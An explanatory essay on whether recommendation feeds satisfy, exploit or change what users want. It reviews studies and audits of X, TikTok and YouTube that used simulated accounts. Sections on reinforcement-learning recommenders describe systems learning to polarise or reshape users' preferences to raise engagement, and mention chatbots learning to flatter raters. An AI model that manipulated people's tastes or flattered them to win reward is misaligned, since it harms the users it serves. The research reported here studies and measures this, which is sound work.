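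Some of the studies support this. One Bonsai participant wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was "wrong" to write that down when other people had to live through it. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, people who had been interviewed rated every feed lower, including the baseline, so the interview itself changed their answers. A gap of six percentage points between two feeds is small compared with that kind of uncertainty.

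In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to get around the problem by having 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 design a news feed for an invented person. The participants had said they wanted high-quality news but had engaged with posts from unreliable sources. They picked better sources for the invented person than an engagement-maximizing feed did, but people may be stricter when choosing for someone else. The researchers also excluded the four people who showed no gap between words and behaviour, so the study can't show how common the gap is.

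Other results don't fit the idea that people only give flattering answers. Milli and colleagues re-ranked roughly twenty tweets for each participant by what that participant had asked for. The re-ranked timelines were less angry and less partisan, mostly because they contained fewer tweets from participants' political opponents and fewer attacks on participants' own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, although people trying to look good would presumably have claimed to want fewer of those too.

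The time limits are more direct evidence against the objection, because setting a limit is a choice with consequences. Someone who was only expressing an ideal could have switched the limits off for good, and about 4% of the group did. Allcott and colleagues considered whether the others were confused or trying to please the researchers. They argue against both explanations because participants kept their limits for twelve weeks, and the people who used them most tended to be those who had said they wanted to cut down.

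Ana's choice a day ahead and her choice on the night are both behaviour, so nobody can prefer the second merely because actions are better evidence than words. A defender of engagement has to explain why the later choice should count for more. Survey answers with nothing at stake can still be criticised as mere words, so most of the case for the impulse view rests on binding choices that people made in advance.

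### Telling an impulse from a changed taste

Advance choices can also help separate this view from the view that feeds change wants. In the two-system model, what Ana would choose for tomorrow stays the same however long she uses the feed. To test this, researchers could have her and other users make binding choices of the next evening's clips over ten weeks, with some people on the personalized feed and others on a baseline. If Ana still picks arguments two times in ten after ten weeks, and still watches them to the end whenever the feed offers them, impulse is enough to explain what she watches. If she picks them six times in ten when people on the baseline have moved only from two to three, her considered ranking has shifted as well.

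Ana's choice of what her feed shows has to be binding because people give up on plans they never keep. If she expects to end up watching arguments anyway, she might stop asking for recipes even though she still wants them. She has no reason to do that if the feed will show her only what she picked.

None of the experiments above tracked advance choices of content in this way. The lasting effect of Allcott and colleagues' payments comes closest, but that effect was on minutes of use. Participants may have wanted the apps less, or they may have lost the habit of reaching for the phone without any change in what they wanted.

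Regret is a less reliable guide. If a feed exploits an impulse, its user should keep regretting the time she spends on it. If her regret fades while her viewing stays the same, the feed may have improved, or she may have come to like what she used to regret. By week 8 Ana no longer minds the arguments, so a platform that tracked only her regret would record a success.

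## The view that feeds change what people want

By week 8, Ana picks argument clips even when she chooses a day ahead. On the third view, her feed may have given her this taste because the change raised engagement. Argument clips are plentiful and she watches them to the end, so she is easier to keep on the app if she likes them than if she likes recipes. Nobody at the platform has to plan this. If engineers keep whichever method of choosing posts brings the most engagement over the following months, they will also keep methods that raise engagement by changing what she wants.

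### How a system can gain by changing its users

The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised this worry in 2019 about recommenders that use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program takes a series of actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its policy to increase the total. The number of steps over which it totals the rewards is its *horizon*. A *myopic* system has a horizon of one step, so it picks posts to get the next click. A system with a longer horizon can pick a post that loses a click today if it leads to three next week. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) summarizes Russell's concern that such a system may learn to pick posts for their long-term influence on a user as well as for her current interests.

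Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) argue in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a recommender judged on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve either by predicting better or by changing its audience so that clicks become easier to predict. It might shift people's interests, or drive away people whose clicks are hard to predict. A myopic system normally doesn't change its audience in this way, because the benefit arrives later.

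But changing the training procedure can be enough to expose it. In one of their tests, a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its own future self. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. Programs that learned from the current round's reward alone did not cooperate, as intended. The researchers then trained many programs side by side and periodically replaced the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth. Now the programs often cooperated, although each one still learned from current reward alone. A platform selects in much the same way when it runs several versions of a feed for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement.

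Krueger and colleagues repeated the comparison in a small simulated news service. Showing an article raised readers' interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. With the copying procedure, the system's predictions improved sooner, and readers' interests drifted faster and further. Only predictors with an accuracy above 60% showed the effect. The researchers stress that they built the drift into the simulation and were testing whether training could increase it.

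Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a reinforcement learning system on simulated readers of political news. At each of 30 steps, the system recommends an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing reader starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Every article from the opposing side makes a partisan reader more likely to click on articles from her own side, up to a 75% chance. This rule simplifies a finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

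The system learned to infer which side a reader was on, show her mostly articles from the other side, and then spend the second half of the session on articles from her own. Suppose that eight right-wing articles are enough to polarize the left-wing reader as much as possible. Those eight get 0.8 clicks on average, and the 22 left-wing articles that follow get 16.5, for a total of 17.3. Showing her 30 left-wing articles from the start would get only 12. The system had no way to polarize centrist readers, so it showed them what they already liked.

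A much cruder policy performed about as well. It recommended at random for the first ten steps, which exposed readers to some opposing articles by chance, and then stuck with the source that had the best click rate. The learned strategy therefore gained little, yet the system settled on that strategy every time the researchers retrained it.

### A model in which rewards can change

Standard models of reinforcement learning assume one fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace it with a whole family, one for each state of mind a person could be in. The symbol θₜ stood for Ana's preferences earlier. Here it covers everything in her mind that affects how she judges what happens, including her beliefs and mood. Let cₜ be her outside circumstances and xₜ what the system does at step t. The model then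 needs two rules:

- a rule for how things develop, which gives the probability of each possible cₜ₊₁ and θₜ₊₁ from cₜ, θₜ and xₜ
- a reward function R_θ(c, x, c′) for every θ, which scores a step from circumstances c to c′ as a person in that state of mind would score it

The same evening of argument clips can therefore score 2 by Ana's preferences in week 1 and 8 by her preferences in week 8.

To define influence, Carroll and colleagues compare a policy π with a baseline π₀ that does nothing. Over a horizon of H steps, π influences the person if her states of mind follow a different probability distribution than they would under the baseline:

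P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ | π₀)

An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is best by that objective changes the user. The definition deliberately includes side effects, where the change itself does nothing to advance the objective. But it applies only to the best policies. A real system may never find them, and a badly trained one may influence people even when its objective creates no incentive to do so.

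The objective that matters most for feeds is *real-time reward*, one of eight that the paper compares. It adds up the scores that the person gives at each step, in whatever state of mind she is in by then:

U = Σ R_θₜ(cₜ, xₜ, cₜ₊₁), for t from 0 to H − 1

A feed trained to maximize total clicks does roughly this, because every click comes from the user as she is at that moment. Clicks may not reflect approval, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' party guest example, but even if R_θ only counts clicks, the feed still has an incentive to move Ana into a state of mind in which she clicks more.

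### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can show him some, which makes him a believer by the next step, or do nothing, which returns him to his old self. Bob scores these actions very differently as a believer than as his old self.

| Bob's state of mind | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
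|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Doing nothing throughout earns 10H. Showing conspiracy theories throughout earns −100 at the first step and 100 at every later one, for a total of 100H − 200. Doing nothing earns more over two steps (20 against 0), but showing conspiracy theories earns more over three (100 against 30), and the gap grows with each additional step. Bob's original objection counts only once, because he no longer holds it after the first step.

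One objection is that if natural Bob hates the thought of a lifetime of conspiracy theories, he should have scored the first step at −10,000. Carroll and colleagues answer that influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, and the adjustments would never end. They accept that adding the two Bobs' scores assumes a common scale, and that philosophers and economists dispute whether one exists.

They also tell a second story with the same payoffs. Diana is lying tired on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. She hates the nudges while she is tired, but once she is energized she is glad of them and wants more. Many people who object to what happens to Bob would approve of the trainer, or at least hesitate to object to it. An influence incentive is therefore not in itself evidence of harm, and a feed that gradually led Ana to like flamenco could have one too.

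### When influence pays

The paper's Theorem 1 gives a more general condition. It applies to settings with finitely many states and no chance events, where the person has two possible states of mind, θ_old and θ_new. One particular action moves her from the old to the new, and nothing moves her back. (Bob falls just outside the theorem, since he recovers when the system leaves him alone.)

Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step over an endless run. The circumstances are c₀ at the start and c* just after the influence. Suppose that some policy π satisfies

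r̄(π, c*, θ_new) − max r̄(π′, c₀, θ_old) > ε

for some ε above zero, where the maximum is over all policies π′ that never influence her. Then, for any sufficiently long horizon, every policy that maximizes real-time reward influences her. In words, if a changed person can yield more per step in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, a system that looks far enough ahead does best by changing her.

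The proof relies on the loss from changing a user's tastes occurring once, while the gain recurs at every later step. Suppose Ana likes ten posts a night with her old tastes and would like twelve with new ones, but the feed loses 60 likes in total during the transition because she skips things she doesn't yet enjoy. The feed makes up that loss after 30 nights with her new tastes. If the gain were only 0.2 likes a night, it would take 300 nights.

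So a tiny gain is enough, but the theorem puts no limit on how long "sufficiently long" may be. A platform could have an incentive to change users if it optimizes for the next year, but not if it optimizes for the next month. The condition fails if changed users engage less, as the dissatisfied viewers in Knight's model of streaming might.

### Why a short horizon is not a cure

Keeping feeds myopic is an obvious remedy, but it doesn't always work. It rules out any influence that takes several steps to carry out, and Bob is safe with a horizon of one or two steps. Carroll and colleagues show how it can fail with an example in which a feed can give a user who trusts it either ordinary news or clickbait. The clickbait earns more reward at once, but it leaves her disillusioned with the recommendations, so everything the feed shows her afterwards earns less. A myopic system picks the clickbait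 because the loss lies beyond its horizon, while a system that looked further ahead would mostly serve news.

Optimizing over a longer horizon helps avoid clickbait, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring it. But a longer horizon could also reward other strategies, such as building a compulsive habit over many sessions. Which effect is larger will depend on the platform and the kind of influence.

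Similarly, chatbots trained on people's ratings of their answers can learn to flatter the raters, even if each rating covers a single answer. Carroll and colleagues treat both this flattery and clickbait as documented examples of undesirable influence, but neither shows that a system has changed anyone's lasting tastes.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a feed is optimizing. Suppose a platform predicts, for each video, how long the user's whole session will last after showing it. It shows the video with the highest prediction, logs what happens, retrains the predictor and repeats. Each choice seems short-sighted, but if the predictions are good enough and users' behaviour follows stable rules, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as reinforcement learning over the whole session. YouTube was ranking by predicted watch time in the session in 2016, according to the paper. X's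 published formula adds up predicted reactions to a single post, which is a short horizon. But if X's engineers choose the formula's weights by testing which version keeps people coming back for months, the weights reflect a longer horizon.

### Forecasting a shift from past logs

If horizon length is an unreliable guide, a platform could try to forecast how a new feed would change its users before launching it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this with ordinary logs of what users saw and chose.

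Carroll and colleagues represent the user's preferences θₜ and each item x as lists of numbers, as in Boutilier and colleagues' idealized recommender, but they let the preferences change. An item's value to the user is θₜ·x, which is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Carroll and colleagues also assume a known link between preferences and choices, in which the user is more likely to pick items with a higher value but sometimes picks others. The method has three steps.

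- A neural network reads a user's history and estimates her current preferences. Nobody can observe these, so the researchers train the network on choices instead. They combine its estimate with the next list of items, use the assumed link to predict what she will pick, and adjust the network until the predictions fit the logs.
- To test a new feed, they let it choose a list of items for the simulated user. The network's estimate of her preferences determines how likely she is to pick each one, and they draw a choice at random with those probabilities.
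- They add this invented choice to her history and repeat. Many such runs give a forecast of how her preferences would develop under the new feed.

A forecast doesn't reveal whether a shift is bad. The researchers avoid defining bad shifts and instead name a few *safe shifts* that they are willing to trust. One is no change at all from the user's initial preferences. Another is the change that would occur with random recommendations, which they call the natural shift and use as a stand-in for having no recommender. They then ask how much the items a user picks on the new feed would be worth to her if her preferences had developed safely:

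distance = Σ expected value of (θₜ·xₜ − θₜˢᵃᶠᵉ·xₜ)

If an argument clip is worth 5 to Ana with the tastes the feed has given her, but would be worth 1 after weeks of random clips, it adds 4 to the distance. The measure is deliberately cautious, so it would also flag flamenco if she came to love it through the feed but never would have through random videos.

### Simulated users who choose convenient tastes

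The researchers needed users whose true preferences they could look up, so they simulated them. They adapted a model from Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, in which people partly choose what to value. A person has a worldview α, and U(α, z) is how good action z looks from it. In the model's simplest form, she picks her next worldview α′ to maximize

(1 − λ) U(α′, z(α′)) + λ U(α, z(α′))

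where z(α′) is what she would do if she held α′. The first term is how satisfied she would be with her behaviour once she had changed, and the second is how that same behaviour looks to her now. If λ is 1, only her present values count. If it is 0, she adopts whichever worldview will be best pleased with what it gets.

Suppose λ is 0.7. Ana currently loves recipes, which are worth 4 to her, while arguments are worth 1. If she came to love arguments instead, arguments would be worth 8 to her. Staying as she is scores 4 and changing scores 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.1, so she stays. If the feed then starts showing duller recipes, worth only 2 to her, staying scores 2 and she changes. Bernheim and colleagues prove that, in the basic case with two worldviews, the best choice is always one or the other, not a blend, unless she is indifferent between them. A small change in what the feed offers can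 therefore make her switch completely from one worldview to the other.

The simulated users in the 2022 study also form expectations about what the recommender will show them and adjust their preferences to match. A feed that exploits this influences people who change their own preferences, for reasons that make sense to them at the time. This is fairly different from what people usually mean by "manipulation", though Carroll and colleagues use that word.

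### What happened in the simulation

The simulated tastes are directions on a circle, and all users start near 130 degrees. The researchers made users more predictable when their tastes lie in two other regions of the circle, which gives a recommender an incentive to move them there. They compared a myopic policy, a long-horizon policy, and a long-horizon policy with a penalty for departing from the two safe shifts. Each cell below shows the total value of the items users chose, judged by one set of preferences.

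| Preferences used to judge the items | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the user has at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Her initial ones | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those she would have after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon policy got the most engagement and moved users strongly towards one region of the circle. The items it led them to had slightly negative value under their initial preferences. The long-horizon policy's sum was 35% below the myopic policy's, which was 40% below the penalized policy's. The myopic policy pulled users towards the same region, but more weakly.

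These percentages need careful interpretation because the researchers trained the penalized policy to maximize the same sum they scored it on. Its high score shows that the training worked, but can't confirm that the sum is a good measure. The penalized policy also got about 30% less engagement than the long-horizon policy, a loss few platforms would willingly accept.

All these figures use the simulated users' true preferences, which a real platform would not have. When the researchers used the neural network for both training and scoring, it still ranked the penalized policy above the unpenalized one, but it scored the unpenalized policy at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A platform using this method could have identified the worse feed and still badly underestimated how much it changed what people wanted.

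### The links that nobody has measured

For the third view to be right about a real feed, the feed must change people's tastes, the changed users must engage more, and the training process must detect this effect. All the simulations assume the first two conditions and test the third. Carroll and colleagues write that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured", and that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would manipulate. Companies including Facebook and YouTube have worked on reinforcement learning for recommendations, so the third condition is at least plausible. But in 2024 Carroll and colleagues still treated it as an open question whether such systems had learned harmful long-term strategies.

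The psychological evidence behind the simulations is mostly about changes in beliefs and attitudes, not changes in what people want. Krueger and colleagues rely on a finding that people rate a fake news story as more accurate if they have seen it before, and Kasirzadeh and Evans rely on the polarization finding. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that they use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, and θ in the 2024 model includes all of them. Ana's lower opinion of the mayor would count as influence in that model, even though it doesn't change what she wants from her feed.

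If feeds change what people want in the way these models describe, tastes should move towards whatever the feed can easily supply and predict. If a platform randomly assigned people to versions of a feed that optimize over different time horizons, the groups' advance choices should increasingly differ. A feed that behaved like the one in Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation would also keep showing people things they rarely click on, and gain more clicks later. An ordinary recommender looks similar at first because it has to try out unfamiliar topics, but it should stop showing a topic once the user has ignored it often enough.

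In Ana's case, even that sign would be missing. She watched the argument clips to the end from week 1, so the feed never lost views by showing them. It could have changed her taste while optimizing only for the next view.

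## What audits with simulated accounts can and cannot show

Researchers outside a platform can't observe Ana's tastes, and they can rarely inspect the whole system that picks her clips. But they can use simulated accounts to test how that system responds to different kinds of user.

### From a new account to a result

*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical audit, run with 68 accounts on TikTok's website. The researchers gave the accounts ages from 18 to 24 and connected them through servers in the United States. They assigned most accounts a topic and a position on it, such as the belief that the earth is flat.

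To seed the interest, an account next searched for phrases such as "proof earth is flat", watched 25 matching videos to the end, and liked and bookmarked each one. After a day's pause, it browsed the For You page for up to an hour a day. A program passed each video's title, description and transcribed sound to the language model GPT-4.1, which judged whether the video matched the account's topic and side. The account watched, liked and bookmarked matching videos and skipped most others after a second or two.

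The program logged every video, and the researchers compared the mix across days, topics and sides. Other audits compare a personalized feed with a chronological one, or compare two accounts that differ in only one way.

### What the comparison measures

Morosini, Cen and colleagues formalize the single-difference comparison in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They distinguish an account's *signals*, what the platform can see or guess about its owner, from its *behaviour policy*, the rule by which it reacts to posts. In real users the two are correlated. A 25-year-old and a 55-year-old have different birth dates and also like different posts, so if X shows them different things, either difference could be the reason.

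Simulated accounts can separate the two. Let ρ be the behaviour policy, let g₀ and g₁ be two values of a signal, such as an age of 25 and an age of 55, and let Y summarize what an account saw, such as its share of toxic posts. The *estimand*, the quantity the audit tries to estimate, is

Δ = E[Y | g₁, ρ] − E[Y | g₀, ρ]

where E is the average over many accounts. Suppose that 20 accounts with a stated age of 25 see 4% toxic posts on average, and 20 accounts with the same policy and a stated age of 55 see 5%. The estimate of Δ is one percentage point, and apart from chance only the stated age can explain it. This includes knock-on effects. If X shows the older accounts a few more angry posts and the policy likes some of them, X will respond to those likes too.

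In the loop described earlier, a real user responds according to her state, aₜ = r(sₜ, xₜ), and the experience may change that state, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, xₜ, aₜ, eₜ). A simulated account replaces the first step with aₜ = ρ(xₜ) and leaves out the second. It follows the same rule for its thousandth argument clip as for its first. Whatever preferences its persona starts with, it keeps them under any feed π and any baseline π₀:

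θₜ(π) = θₜ(π₀) = θ₀

The induced preference shift is the difference between the first two terms, which are equal by design in an audit with simulated accounts, so it is always zero. The audit can measure how a platform responds to a user, but it cannot measure how a person changes, even with more accounts or longer runs.

The researchers fix the rule for what each simulated account clicks because a real user's clicks depend partly on what the feed has already shown her. Sorting real users by their clicks would therefore mix the platform's influence with the users' own leanings.

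### Tastes written into the program

Researchers could instead let a simulated user's tastes change. For example, an account could start out like Ana in week 1, picking arguments for the next evening in two choices out of ten, and the researchers could add k to that number for every 100 argument clips the account is shown. Over ten weeks, the personalized feed shows the account 500 such clips, and the chronological feed would have shown 200. The induced shift is then 3k, which is zero if k is 0 and three choices in ten if k is 1. The audit measured the extra 300 clips, but the size of the shift also depends on k, which the researchers made up.

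Kasirzadeh and Evans gave their simulated readers a rule of this kind, which was reasonable because they wanted to know what a system would learn if people reacted that way. An audit that used the rule would be assuming that people react that way, which is what it is supposed to find out.

If a language model plays a user who changes her mind, the audit still relies on an assumption about how tastes develop, but the assumption is harder to see because it is inside the model. Researchers could instead estimate how tastes develop from real people, but then the evidence of change would come from those people and not from the simulated accounts.

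More lifelike agents don't solve this problem either. *PersonaAct* (2026) trained agents to predict a user's actions from a video's images and sound, then ran them on the Chinese platforms Bilibili, Douyin and Kuaishou. It found that the variety of recommended videos declined with use. This is a change in what the feeds showed. Real users might have become bored with the narrower feed or come to prefer it, but the agents could do neither.

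### What X showed 1,120 accounts

Morosini and colleagues built 14 personas from census data and a Pew Research Center classification of American political types, and ran 80 accounts for each. The language model GPT-4o, playing the persona, read every post and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. For 24 days starting on election day in November 2024, each account was scheduled to browse eight times a day for about ten minutes, spending half the time on X's For You feed and half on its chronological Following feed. The accounts saw more than 200,000 posts.

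The table shows how much more or less common each kind of post was on For You than on Following. Differences in brackets are small enough to be due to chance.

| Kind of post | Share of Following feed | All accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | (−6.1%) | (−1.4%) | −17.0% |
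| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | (−4.0%) |
| Setting groups against each other | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| By authors with many followers | 64.5% | (+3.4%) | −11.0% | +38.4% |

These percentages are relative changes. Toxic posts rose from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%, and political posts rose from 38% to about 43%. Political posts had the smaller relative increase, but their share of the feed grew more, by about 5 percentage points compared with about 1.5 for toxic posts.

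X's For You feed increased right-leaning posts about equally for left- and right-leaning accounts. If it had only given each side more of what it agreed with, the increase would have been mainly for right-leaning accounts. The result counts somewhat against the view that feeds satisfy existing wants, at least for these accounts in those weeks. However, the Following feed used as the baseline already reflected X's choices, because GPT-4o had chosen whom to follow from X's suggestions. For You also draws on posts from the whole platform, so the figures measure the full effect of switching feeds, not just the effect of ranking.

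The researchers estimated Δ by changing one signal at a time. Within each persona, 20 accounts kept the original profile, and three other groups of 20 had a different location, age or gender. The signals made little difference when averaged over all personas. Two of the 18 average effects were statistically significant, and neither remained so after correcting for the number of tests.

For individual personas, 26 of 252 effects were significant, where chance alone would produce about 13. Joint tests also rejected the hypothesis that the signals had no effect. X therefore seems to respond to who a user appears to be, but in different directions for different personas, so the effects cancel out in the average. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory.

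### TikTok and the cooking videos

Pecher and colleagues studied *exposure drift*, a gradual change in the mix of items a feed shows one account. Their topics were the flat earth, vaccination, climate change and US politics, with cooking as a neutral comparison. The accounts came across more than 80,000 different videos.

In September 2025, the researchers seeded 32 accounts, each with cooking and one of the four disputed topics. Videos on an account's two topics soon made up about 70% of its feed, but nearly all of those videos were about cooking. Three days in, the researchers seeded the accounts with another 25 videos on the disputed topic, which barely changed the mix.

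They seeded another 32 accounts, eight per topic, with a disputed topic alone, though these accounts also watched and liked any cooking video they were shown. Over 15 days, the accounts seeded with US politics saw 5,117 videos on their topic, compared with 735 for the flat earth, 126 for vaccines and 6 for climate change. In the politics accounts' feeds, politics settled at 60–80% of videos and cooking at about 25%. For the other three topics, cooking came to dominate the feed, which Pecher and colleagues call a neutralizing effect. They doubt that popularity fully explains the difference, because hashtags on vaccines and on US politics are about equally popular.

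The result depends on how the accounts behaved. They liked every cooking video as well as every video on their own topic, so TikTok could get likes by recommending recipes. An account that skipped recipes would have seen a different mix. For climate change, the seeding may have failed, in which case TikTok had no registered interest to neutralize. Most of the early recommendations were unrelated to any of the accounts' interests, and TikTok often blocks searches about climate change.

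The researchers also tested whether feeds drifted towards one political side. Accounts seeded with one side of US politics mostly saw that side throughout. In January 2026, four more accounts searched for, watched and liked both sides equally. TikTok mostly showed them videos opposing right-wing politics. On a scale from −1 (all opposing) to 1 (all supporting), their feeds moved from about −0.7 to −0.8 in nine days. If the score is the share of supporting videos minus the share of opposing ones, opposing videos rose from about 85% to 90% of the political videos.

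These accounts had no preference between the sides, so the tilt must have come from TikTok's ranking or from the videos available. Pecher and colleagues point out that events in the United States at the time may explain the tilt, and that earlier audits had found TikTok favouring right-leaning videos. With only four accounts, the result is weak evidence about TikTok in general.

### YouTube with the viewer taken out

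*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used real viewing histories instead of invented personas. The researchers picked 125 histories, each 120 videos long, from a panel that recorded Americans' desktop browsing between October 2021 and December 2022. In 32 of them, almost all the news videos were centrist. The other 93 came from heavy viewers of far-right news, who accounted for only about 1% of the panel's histories.

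For each person's watch history, four bots watched the first 60 videos in the same order, so that YouTube had the same record for all of them. One bot then watched the person's remaining 60 videos. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One always took the top sidebar video, one took a random sidebar video, and one took a random homepage video.

On average, the rule-following bots ended up with less partisan videos than the person had watched. The gap was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers and small for centrists. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but lasted longer on the homepage.

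This counts against the claim that YouTube led passive viewers towards extremes, at least after it changed its algorithm in 2019. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also conclude that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences, but this depends on how they define a preference. They take the partisanship of what a user watched and subtract that of what a rule-following bot watched. If her videos average 0.20 and the bot's 0.12, her preference is 0.08. That is a fair measure of what her choices added to the recommendations over 60 videos. But she may have used YouTube for years before the panel recorded her, and the 0.08 would include any taste she had picked up there.

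The view that feeds satisfy existing wants also predicts what happens when a person loses the recommender. The experiment can't test that prediction because it runs the recommender with bots instead of people.

### Cartoons in Kyrgyz

Researchers can also give a simulated viewer a clear preference and check whether the platform's recommendations follow it. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) did this in Kyrgyzstan, where many parents fear that YouTube is making their children speak Russian instead of Kyrgyz.

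The researchers used browsers set to Kyrgyz, on computers in Kyrgyzstan. Each simulated viewer first watched ten videos of one kind, either children's or adults' and either in Kyrgyz or in Russian. It then took eight browsing steps, choosing at random among recommendations and the homepage, while the researchers recorded the top six recommendations at each step. Students in Bishkek, the capital, labelled the languages of all 10,741 videos by hand.

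Viewers that had watched Russian children's videos got mostly Russian recommendations at all eight steps, and viewers that had watched Kyrgyz videos for adults got mostly Kyrgyz ones. Kyrgyz children's videos had a weaker effect. Kyrgyz was the most common language at the first step, but by the eighth, English videos and videos without words were both more common. The odds that a recommendation was in English were 1.75 times the odds that it was in Kyrgyz. Viewers that had watched Kyrgyz children's videos got fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than viewers with no history.

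A shortage of videos doesn't explain this, since two Kyrgyz channels alone offer more than 1,300 hours for children. The simulated children's random clicks may have weakened the signal, because a child who kept choosing Kyrgyz cartoons would have shown a clearer preference. But the simulated adults also clicked at random, and YouTube kept recommending Kyrgyz videos to them. It also kept recommending Kyrgyz videos when the simulated child used a device on which an adult had been watching in Kyrgyz.

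So YouTube served one group's signalled preference much better than another's. Escher and colleagues also claim that its priorities actively shape the identities of Kyrgyz children. Their evidence is about eight months of observing and interviewing 15 families. They found that 70 of the 74 videos they saw children watch were in Russian, and that children repeated phrases from them. That makes an influence plausible, but parents in some of these households also speak mostly Russian to their children. The simulated viewers can't show whether YouTube has this effect, because they have no language of their own that watching videos could change.

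### Whether the platform accepts the account

An audit can go wrong if the platform never detects the interest that researchers tried to give an account. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu (2026) first had accounts passively watch partisan videos, which barely affected their recommendations. They then had 20 accounts search for well-known channels, such as CNN or Fox News, and watch 50 of those channels' videos a day for three days.

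To check the result, Yan and Wu fetched about 60 recommendations per account without playing them, and labelled them by hand. An account passed if more than 35% of its recommendations were political and videos from its own side outnumbered those from the other. Seventeen of the 20 accounts passed, four of them after extra training. On average, left-leaning accounts got 45% left-leaning videos and 5% right-leaning ones.

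This check rules out failed seeding, but it also removes accounts that TikTok was slow to personalize. Any estimate of how strongly TikTok personalizes that is based on the remaining accounts would therefore be too high. Yan and Wu avoid much of this problem by measuring comment sections instead. TikTok showed their accounts nearly the same comments under each video, but for about a quarter of the videos, the order differed noticeably between left-leaning and right-leaning accounts.

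Platforms also try to detect bots. Morosini and colleagues added human-like delays, matched each account's internet address to its stated location and created the accounts gradually. X still temporarily locked some of the accounts.

Mosnar, Skurla and colleagues (2025) had more trouble in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*. TikTok banned five of their accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards, and in Italy it banned accounts so quickly that they couldn't run the audit there. They used European data protection law to request TikTok's records of their accounts. The viewing histories were almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary accounts used only through the website, so TikTok may ignore likes and follows made there. Pecher and colleagues also used the website, so their accounts' likes may have had little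 effect on their feeds.

The realism of simulated accounts matters more for some results than for others. Morosini and colleagues argue that their estimate of Δ doesn't require GPT-4o to behave like a person, because any constant bias in how it plays a persona affects both groups equally and cancels out. But a bias could also change how much X relies on a signal. The researchers told the accounts to react to at least one post in five so that X would have enough data. With that much data, X might give little weight to a birth date that it would use for a less active user. The comparison between For You and Following depends more directly on realism, because GPT-4o's likes helped shape what For You showed.

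### Findings that go out of date

Mosnar and colleagues set out to repeat earlier audits of what drives TikTok's recommendations, the oldest of which was about three and a half years old. The work took roughly nine person-months. One team had published incomplete code, and the link to another team's code no longer worked. TikTok had also changed the structure of its pages, and about one item in four was now an advertisement.

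Their results differed from the earlier ones. Watch time had replaced following a creator as the strongest influence on later recommendations. In one of the older audits, the feeds of two accounts that behaved identically were 35% similar, judging by hashtags, but now they were only about 10% similar. With this much random variation, a difference between two accounts means very little, so Morosini and colleagues ran 20 accounts for each condition.

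The choice of measure also affected whether location appeared to transform a feed or change it only moderately. Mosnar and colleagues compared accounts in the United States with accounts in other countries. On a strict measure of shared hashtags, similarity across countries was about a tenth of that within the United States. On a lenient measure, it was about 65% across countries and 80–90% within the United States.

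Mosnar and colleagues can't say how much of the change since the earlier audits came from TikTok's algorithm, from the videos on the platform or from differences in method. The earlier teams hadn't published the recommendations they collected, so nobody can reanalyse them. The 39.2% increase in toxic posts on X is a figure from November 2024, and X has since changed its ranking weights.

As a remedy, Mosnar and colleagues propose repeating audits over time. If the simulated accounts follow a fixed behaviour policy, any change in the results must come from the platform or its content. But an account run by GPT-4o will behave the same way next year only if the same version of GPT-4o is still available.

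### The pressure a feed applies

These audits can measure the *pressure* a feed applies to a given kind of user, meaning how much the items it shows someone who behaves in a set way differ from those of a stated baseline. For example, researchers could write a policy that follows the cooks, football club and newspaper that Ana follows and finishes every argument clip, then run 20 copies on the personalized feed and 20 on a chronological one. If the copies on the personalized feed saw twelve argument clips a night and those on the chronological feed saw five, the pressure on such a viewer would be seven clips a night.

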